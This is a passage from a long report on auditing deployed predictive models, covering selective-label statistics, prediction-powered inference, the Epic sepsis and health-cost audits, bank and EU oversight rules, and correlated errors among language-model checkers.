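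One unrecorded habit can break that assumption. Suppose a foreman chose which 90 unflagged mains to inspect by going wherever the ground was wet, and his crew found 27 defects. If nobody recorded the wet ground, an analyst would assume that every unflagged main had the same one in ten chance of being inspected. The analyst would then estimate 270 missed defects and a recall of 13%, when the real figures are about 90 and 31%.

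Doubly robust methods add a second model, which predicts the outcomes of uninspected cases. The combined estimate is right if either the weights or the predicted outcomes are right. But neither model can account for the wet ground, so both may be wrong.

Every kind of case must also have had some chance of selection. If crews never inspect plastic mains, the weight for a plastic main would be 1 divided by zero. This is one reason standard corrections often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* describes this failure and proposes accepting the experts' judgment as the outcome wherever they consistently agree. That could work for plastic mains if the foremen are right about them, but it provides no way to check whether they are.

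Without these assumptions, an analyst can often give only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, and gives exact estimates only under the two assumptions above. The ranges can be too wide to use. Before the utility drew its sample, for example, it could only place its recall between 4% and 100%.

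### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Unrecorded facts matter less if similar cases went to people who acted at different rates. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in a method called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70. From the lenient judge's 90, the analyst removes the 20 with the highest risk predicted by the model. The analyst then counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to return and compares that with the number who failed to return among the strict judge's 70. All of these outcomes are on record, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The method can't test a release rate above 90%, though, because neither judge released more than that.

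*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies. In one of its policy simulations, following the algorithm's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A real court might not achieve these gains. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a later bail study in which outcomes were also known for only some defendants, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

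A utility could try the same comparison by randomly assigning 500 suspect mains to each of two supervisors. Suppose the first inspects 300 of hers, and the second inspects 100 of his and finds 30 defects. If the model's top 100 among the first supervisor's 300 inspected mains include 45 defects, that is 15 more than the second supervisor found with the same number of inspections, give or take about 13. This tests the model only on mains the first supervisor chose to inspect, since some of the model's top choices may be among the 200 she did not.

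In practice, supervisors usually have their own districts, and the one with the oldest mains will find the most defects regardless of their judgment. Assigning mains to supervisors at random would fix that. Many methods that compare decision-makers also assume monotonicity, which here means that a supervisor who inspects more mains would inspect all the ones that a colleague who inspects fewer would. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains one way to test this. If two supervisors with similar mains inspect the same share of them, monotonicity implies that they choose the same mains, so they should find about the same number of defects. A clear difference means they are using different criteria to choose mains.

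*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies when such differences are enough to work out a model's true error rate, and calls the conditions for an exact answer overly strong. The comparison is therefore most useful when an organisation already assigns cases to decision-makers at random. An organisation that doesn't could instead inspect a random sample of cases, which requires fewer assumptions.

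### Withholding action at random

Random inspection finds missed defects, but it can't show whether a serviced pump would have failed without the service. To find that out, the utility has to leave some flagged pumps unserviced. If it picks 20 of the 100 flagged pumps at random and doesn't service them, about 8 should fail, which gives a hit rate of 40%. About 6 of the 80 serviced pumps (8%) should fail, and the difference between the two rates measures how much servicing reduces failures. With only 20 unserviced pumps, the hit rate is uncertain (roughly 22% to 61%), and the test leads to about 6 extra failures.

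That may be acceptable for a cheap pump with a standby unit, but not for a helicopter gearbox or a child at risk. The test is less risky when crews can't service everything at once anyway. If they can handle ten pumps a week, the utility can choose the order at random and record which pumps fail while they wait. This doesn't increase the number of pumps that wait, but the utility gives up servicing the most urgent ones first.

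### Prediction-powered inference

A utility that has opened a random sample of pipes usually also has model scores for all the pipes it hasn't opened. Prediction-powered inference uses the scores to make an estimate more precise, and uses the opened pipes to correct the model's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for a mean:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

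The first term is the average model score, f, over the N unopened pipes. The second is the model's average error on the n opened ones, where Y is 1 for a lead pipe and 0 for any other. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²ₑ/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²ₑ is the variance of the errors f − Y and σ²_f is the variance of the scores.

The hundred pipes from the start of this report can serve as the opened sample. Their average score was 0.35 and 30 were lead, so the model overestimated by 0.05. If 10,000 unopened pipes have an average score of 0.37 and a similar spread, the corrected estimate is 0.37 − 0.05, or 32% lead, plus or minus 7.8 points. The crew's count alone gives 30%, plus or minus 9.0 points. The crew would have had to open about 133 pipes to reach a margin of 7.8 points without the model.

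The method stays valid with a poor model because the model's scores cancel out on average. When the opened pipes are a random sample, they have the same expected score as the unopened ones, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the expected value of Y. A model that gave every pipe 0.90 would overestimate the opened pipes by 0.60, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 0.30, the rate the crew found in those pipes.

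A poor model can still make the estimate less precise if its scores vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the scores in both terms by a weight λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 removes the model's scores from the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

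*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows both the protection and its main weakness in simulations with 200 verified cases, a larger set of 2,000, and a coverage target of 95%.

| Predictions used | Width of interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 94.9% |
| From the true relationship | 0.45 | 95.0% |
| From a crude model fixed in advance | 1.22 | 94.9% |
| From a model fitted to the same 200 cases | 0.43 | 87.1% |
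| From models fitted to some of the cases and applied to the others | 0.56 | 94.0% |

The crude model slightly reduced precision but did not affect validity. Using the same cases to fit a model and then correct it produced the narrowest interval, but that interval missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this double-dipping and reports the same problem in housing price data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes how organisations with no separately trained model can avoid it. They divide the verified cases into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others.

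The better the predictions, the more checking the method saves. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on datasets with known outcomes by hiding most of them. The test most like field inspection was on deforestation in the Amazon, where the true outcomes came largely from field visits and the predictions from satellite images. The method needed 21 verified parcels of land instead of 35 to show that any deforestation had occurred. The saving was larger for identifying spiral galaxies (189 images instead of 449) and smaller for an analysis of health insurance (5,569 people instead of 6,653). Treating the predictions as true outcomes gave intervals that missed the right answer in every test.

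By the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using a model's predictions reduces the number of cases that need to be verified by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. For the hundred pipes, R² is 0.27, and the reduction was 25%. The planning formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 verified cases.

A random sample is still needed. Suppose the utility had opened only the 20 pipes with a score of 0.90, and 14 were lead. The model's scores for those pipes were 0.20 too high, but subtracting 0.20 from the uncorrected estimate of 37% gives 17%, which is much further from the truth. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of verification depended on the outcome, every method they tried was biased, including analyzing only the verified cases.

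For the thousand mains, the unknown part of recall was the share of the 900 unflagged mains that had defects. That share is a mean, so the estimator applies directly to the random 90 and the model's scores for the other 810. The utility could also inspect in several rounds, using the results of each to decide where to concentrate the next. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops this approach. The utility would have to record each main's chance of inspection in every round, because the weights depend on those chances.

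## What have independent audits of deployed models found, and who requires them?

Hospitals record what happens to all their patients, including those a model did not flag. An outsider with access to the records can therefore test a hospital's model without the extra inspections that buried pipes require. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for a sepsis model used by hundreds of US hospitals and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

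### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

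Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a recall of 33%. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with alerts, compared with 7% of all stays.

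The alerts were even less useful than the hit rate suggests, because doctors were already treating many of the patients. The model flagged only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

The two AUROC figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A hospital bills for sepsis only if someone has recognised it, so a test based on billing codes leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

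In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing of the scores in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time ignoring scores after a different point in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
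| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment, whichever came first | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score, and the model then appeared to predict what the doctor already knew. Before any sign of treatment, a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient.

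An AUROC of 0.47 is worse than guessing, but it doesn't show that the model ranked patients backwards. Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score. Patients without sepsis often had more time to reach a high score, because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. This difference may explain some of the drop in AUROC, but an alert that comes after the antibiotics is still of little use.

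### Epic's reply and the second version

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied to the 2021 study that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Epic released a new version in 2022, but it had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason for the change. The new version uses a different type of model and Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that it is also trained on data from the hospital that will use it.

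Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured. The new version beat the old one at all four sites. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

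To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They left out cases where the patient met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using such patients' scores. The last column below counts those cases as missed.

| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Hit rate | Recall, counting excluded cases as missed |
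|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 48% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer sepsis cases. The site with the highest AUROC also didn't have the highest share of correct alerts. The model ranked patients by risk more accurately at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a larger share of its alerts were false.

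The hit rates in the table count each patient once, but staff deal with individual alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours for every 21 to 35 such scores. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

The new version was already in use during the test, so its alerts could have affected the outcomes. A case counted as sepsis only if the patient received a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

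None of these figures measures whether patients do better. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by pointing to hospitals that had published good results with the first version. One of those studies was a randomised trial at MetroHealth, where emergency patients whose doctors saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients with usual care. The trial is better evidence of benefit than any AUROC. Its result is compatible with the poor results at Michigan, because an alert can make staff act faster on a suspicion they already have, and because emergency patients are a different group. But the trial covered only one hospital's emergency department and the way its staff responded to alerts, so a hospital that only installs the software can't count on the same benefit.

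### A health score that predicted cost

The sepsis model predicted its target poorly, but a model can also fail by accurately predicting the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses and help with appointments. The score predicted each patient's care costs for the following year as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

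The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. At any given score, the two groups had similar costs the following year, so testing the scores against cost would have revealed little wrong. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse results on several blood tests.

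The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a model that predicted spending correctly ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, rather than 17.7%.

They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the target changed, the comparison isolates its effect.

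The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is a much better response than most audits get, but it depended on cooperation, because no rule required the developer to repeat the analysis.

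Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so patients with little access to care may be sicker than their records show. If Black patients had less access, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

### Wildfire models and the lines that crews cleared

Californian electricity utilities use models to decide where to trim trees, bury cables or replace equipment, because a fallen power line can start a wildfire. These models typically multiply the probability that a stretch of line starts a fire by the damage the fire would do. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety asks utilities to describe in their wildfire plans how they have their data and models independently reviewed. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility, hired the consultancy Energy and Environmental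 Economics to review its 2021 model.

A reviewer can test the first half of that calculation against recorded ignitions, much as a utility can score a manhole ranking against later fires. The second half, the damage estimate, is harder to test because it comes mostly from simulations, and very destructive fires are too rare to show whether the simulated sizes are accurate. The reviewer therefore mostly has to judge the method, the weather and vegetation data, and the assumptions about how long a fire would burn.

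The California Public Utilities Commission compared PG&E's tree-clearing work in 2020 with the company's own risk rankings. Less than 5% of the work under PG&E's enhanced programme was on the 20 power lines with the highest risk, so even a perfect risk model would have done little good that year. In April 2021 the commission placed PG&E under closer oversight, which required it to submit a plan for correcting the problem and to report on its progress every 90 days.

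The commission needed a record of where crews had worked, which no accuracy figure for the model includes. It didn't need to know whether the rankings were right. The Michigan researchers needed the time of each score and each treatment order, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed measures of illness that did not depend on spending. The hospitals and the utility already had all of this data, but the developers' figures omitted it.

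### What makes an auditor independent

An audit requires access to data, but not necessarily to the model's workings. Epic's formula is proprietary, but the Michigan researchers could still test it because the hospital stored every score alongside the patient's record. An organisation that keeps only the alerts, or lets the supplier keep the scores, can't run this test later. Access to the workings does help explain a bad result. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the cost target because they knew what the developer had trained the model to predict.

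An auditor also has to be free to report a bad result. US bank supervisors addressed this after the 2008 financial crisis in joint guidance, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7 and by the OCC (2011), which supervises national banks. Under this guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for building or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They should have explicit authority to challenge the developers, and they should report to someone with enough influence to get problems fixed.

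The guidance treats a model's users as unreliable critics because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. This reason applies well beyond banking. For example, a maintenance manager whose budget grows when the model predicts more failures has little reason to ask whether it predicts too many.

The OCC text recommends judging validators' independence by what they do, including whether the bank has changed or dropped models because of their findings. A separate reporting line doesn't guarantee independence. The text also allows developers to do some of the testing, provided an independent party reviews it critically and does further work.

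Finally, someone has to be able to stop the model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has fixed them, except under very tight constraints. The Michigan researchers could not stop other hospitals from using the sepsis model. As of August 2025, four years after the first audit, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, by Epic's count. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked, but the 2021 audit didn't require any of them to test it.

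Consultants hired by a utility usually have good access, but the utility pays them and can choose someone else next time. A regulator such as the California commission can impose consequences but may lack staff who understand the model. An organisation can divide the work. For example, outside analysts could test the model, and a safety manager who doesn't answer to the model's users could have the authority to switch it off.

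### Bank supervisors' new guidance

On 17 April 2026 the US bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They kept the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get a model changed, and the comparison of model outputs with real outcomes. They also still expect banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code.

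The requirements are looser in other ways. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one leaves the frequency to the bank. The new text also replaces the instruction to stop using a seriously deficient model with a statement that banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that deviates meaningfully from expectations. It states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. That is consistent with the 2011 advice to judge independence by results, but it gives a validator weaker grounds to object when a manager wants the team that built the model to validate it.

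Supervisors will not criticize banks solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to score loans, but not a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision. The bank's own risk management has to determine the controls for the language model. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that the exclusion leaves banks to sort out the hardest questions themselves. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the agencies said they planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic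 systems.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes systems used to decide who gets public benefits, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

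That wording probably excludes many of the models in this report. The act's introductory text gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component, because it directly protects the infrastructure. A model that ranks old pipes for replacement over the next five years is less closely connected to safety, and a utility could reasonably argue that it is a planning tool.

For systems that are covered, the act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

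- The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the level and the measure in the instructions for use. The act doesn't set a minimum figure.
- The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to override its output or stop it, and being aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence.
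- The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
- The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions.
- If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

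The act's duty to suspend use is stronger than anything in the new US bank guidance. But the act requires less independence than the 2011 bank guidance, because providers may assess their own systems before sale for most of the listed uses, including infrastructure and public benefits. The stated accuracy is therefore still self-reported in those cases. Epic also stated its model's accuracy, as 0.76 to 0.83, and requiring Epic to print that range in the instructions would not have revealed that the model did worse at Michigan. Monitoring by the hospital, as the deployer, could have revealed this, but only if the hospital compared scores with outcomes, and the act doesn't prescribe how to do that.

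### Guidance for industrial control systems

Models that advise on pumps, valves and circuit breakers may be connected to the computers that control this equipment, known as operational technology. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its advice to operators is not legally binding.

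The agencies advise operators to consider whether AI is the right tool before connecting it, to test it outside the live system, and to demand information from suppliers about the AI in their products. They also advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to plan for a return to conventional or manual control if the AI fails. They say that language models in particular almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such environments.

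This guidance does more to prevent wrong outputs from causing harm than to establish how often they occur. A plant could follow it closely, with a person approving every recommendation and a working manual fallback, and still not know its model's recall.

| Source of the requirement | Who checks the model | What should follow a bad result | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Generally people with no stake in the result | No use, or use under tight limits, until the bank fixes serious faults | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
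| US bank guidance, 2026 | Objective experts with sufficient independence | The bank considers changing the model | In effect, but not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider before sale in most listed uses, and the deployer during use | The deployer suspends use if there is a risk to people | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | The operator | A return to conventional or manual control | Voluntary |

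None of these four specifies how many cases to check or how to select them. The US rules on lead pipe inventories are unusual because they set a sample size and require random selection.

### The verification coverage proposal

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for reporting the checks on a deployed model. It argues, against a common view, that an AI system can be safely approved for sensitive uses before anyone can explain how it works inside. Society lets surgeons operate without an explanation of how each one thinks, but requires exams, supervision, liability and a way to withdraw their licences. The paper calls for similar arrangements for each specific use of an AI system, because a model that is good at one task can be poor at a very similar one.

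Their measure, verification coverage, has six components:

1. Domain coverage: how much of the actual use falls within the approved purpose.
2. Verifier strength: whether anyone can check the outputs, and how conclusively.
3. Monitoring: whether there is a statistically valid plan to detect failures after release.
4. Accountability: whether a named party is responsible.
5. Contestability: whether people affected can get reasons and appeal.
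6. Revocation: whether there are written triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system, and a named person to act on them.

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Suppose a utility has tested its pipe model on 300 random digs and meets every other condition, but has no written rule for when to stop using the model. Its scores would average 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so under the proposal the utility should not use the model until it has written such a rule. Using the minimum prevents an organisation from making up for a missing safeguard by doing more of something it already does well.

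Konrad and colleagues also graded the rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each component. Medicine did well on approval and review but poorly on monitoring. Credit did well on giving reasons and allowing appeals, because US lenders must explain a refusal. No field got a high grade for revocation, which fits what happened with the first sepsis model. The researchers based the grades on their own judgment and present them as an illustration, not a measurement.

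Their evidence on medical monitoring comes from a 2024 review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reviewers examined documents for 692 devices and found that 62 (9.0%) included a prospective post-market study, meaning one planned in advance that follows the device after it goes on sale. A buyer who reads the approval documents will therefore usually find no commitment to such a study. Some of the other 91% may still be monitored, because a manufacturer or hospital can start a study after the approval documents are written.

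The proposal is untested, and its scoring has a weakness. A system can score 1 for monitoring if a plan exists, even if the results are poor. At a hospital with thorough documentation, the first sepsis model could in principle have scored 1 on all six components even though its alerts before treatment were no better than chance. Konrad and colleagues partly allow for this by asking for the score to be reported next to accuracy figures and by treating a pass as permission to consider using the system, but a buyer who looked only at the coverage score would still be misled.

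### Costs

Getting the ground truth is often the most expensive part of an audit. At Flint's price of $2,500 for a needless dig, 300 random inspections cost $750,000 if none finds lead. For a city with 50,000 lines in the pool, that is $15 per line. A town with 1,000 lines would need about 260 clean inspections to support the same claim of "under 1%", or $650 per line. Cheaper ways of exposing a pipe would reduce both figures but not the ratio between them, so a sampling rule would still cost small organisations the most per line.

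Hospitals already record the outcomes needed to test a model, so they mainly need analysts, whom some still lack. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these tests.

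The second sepsis audit suggests that small organisations could rely partly on audits done elsewhere. The new version beat the old one at all four sites, so another hospital could reasonably expect the same. But the right threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across those sites, so each hospital has to find its own. That takes a much smaller study than a full validation, and several small hospitals with similar patients could share the cost.

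Banks complained about the cost of the 2011 guidance almost from the start. *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes severe strain on the teams that review models, difficulty recruiting, and worries that new models faced too many bureaucratic obstacles. It also attributes the guidance to banks' earlier reckless use of models. Reviewing every minor model each year is probably poor value, and the 2026 guidance sensibly lets banks spend less effort on less important models. Cost is a weaker argument for dropping the instruction to stop using a seriously deficient model, because that instruction costs nothing unless a review finds a serious problem.

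### When audits become paperwork

A more serious objection than cost is that organisations will produce the documents and change nothing. New York City's law on hiring software offers some evidence for this. Since 2023, it has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18.

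That doesn't mean 373 employers broke the law. Some didn't use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that definition, and outsiders can't tell whether they are right. The law also doesn't require the auditor to test whether the tool picks good candidates. Konrad and colleagues add that a rejected applicant has no real way to challenge the tool's role, and that a bad audit result doesn't trigger the tool's withdrawal.

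The audits of the sepsis model and the health score compared each model's output with outcomes its developer had not chosen. Both could have come out in the developer's favour, and the 2026 sepsis audit largely did. By contrast, an audit that only confirms that a policy exists, that someone has signed it and that staff have completed their training can't show that a model is inaccurate.

Deciding in advance what result would end the model's use also makes it harder to keep using it after a bad audit. A hospital could commit to switching off sepsis alerts if, among patients with no sign of treatment yet, those with an alert are no more likely to develop sepsis than those without one. The original model would have failed that test at Michigan, where 5% of the patients it flagged before treatment developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients.

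## Can a second model, a database query or a physical limit serve as an independent check?

An audit can show how often a model is wrong, but it takes months, and a planner has to decide today whether to act on a specific recommendation. Asking a second language model or looking up the facts in a database takes seconds. Either check adds less if it misses the same errors as the checks already in place.

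Suppose a model reviews 1,000 wrong recommendations and misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. The organisation then adds another reviewing model that also misses 10%. If the two models fail independently, the new one misses 10 of those 100, and the pair miss 1% of all the errors. If the pair miss 6%, then 60 errors remain, and the new model has removed only 40% of what the old one let through. In general, for checkers A and B,

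share both miss = share A misses × share B misses among the errors A missed

This is 0.10 × 0.10 in one case and 0.10 × 0.60 in the other. The new model's supplier could truthfully advertise a 10% miss rate in both cases.

A crude check can therefore catch more of the old model's errors than a more accurate one. A database lookup that misses 30% of errors, independently of the old model, would leave 30 errors, half as many as the new model leaves in the 6% case.

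To measure the overlap, an organisation needs a sample of errors that the existing check missed, and it can find them only by establishing the correct answers. If a random audit finds 30 such errors and the new checker catches 12, its estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. They tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. In a 1986 paper, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions written this way fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on a million random tests, and most failed fewer than one in a thousand.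 But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Language models probably have more in common than those students, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

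Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Any errors in the answer key would also add to it, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake. But a maintenance question can also have a tempting wrong answer, and two models can agree on it.

Using a second model from another company helps only a little. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, with other features held equal. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a second accurate model makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to repeat the first model's.

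The 60% figure leaves out how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that also reflects this. It divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 12, and on 9 of those they give the same answer. At least one is wrong on 28, so the measure is 9/28, or 32%. A planner who accepted every answer the two models agreed on would accept 9 of each model's 20 errors.

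For numerical forecasts, correlation limits how much averaging can help. If n forecasters have equally large errors with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the typical error by only 8%. The reduction would be 32% with a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range the paper gives for people, and 42% with independent errors. Even good forecasters share some error, because a surprising outcome makes all of them wrong in the same direction. Comparing the models with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, although the human figures come from other research and may involve easier or harder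 questions.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest 57.7%. When accuracy varies this much, weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a better one. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and two others get the same 70 right and give the same wrong answers to the other 30. A majority vote of the three gets only 70 right.

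In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models each estimated the probability that an agent built on that model would solve a task. All three estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models were overconfident, so they mostly agreed that the agents would succeed. These forecasts are weaker evidence than three reviews of one finished patch would be, because they concerned three different agents and were made before any of the agents had written code.

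When the same models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and only 38% of those agreements were correct. This left about 27 wrong agreements per 100 tasks instead of 76. The improvement may come from seeing the patch as well as from the instruction to find fault with it.

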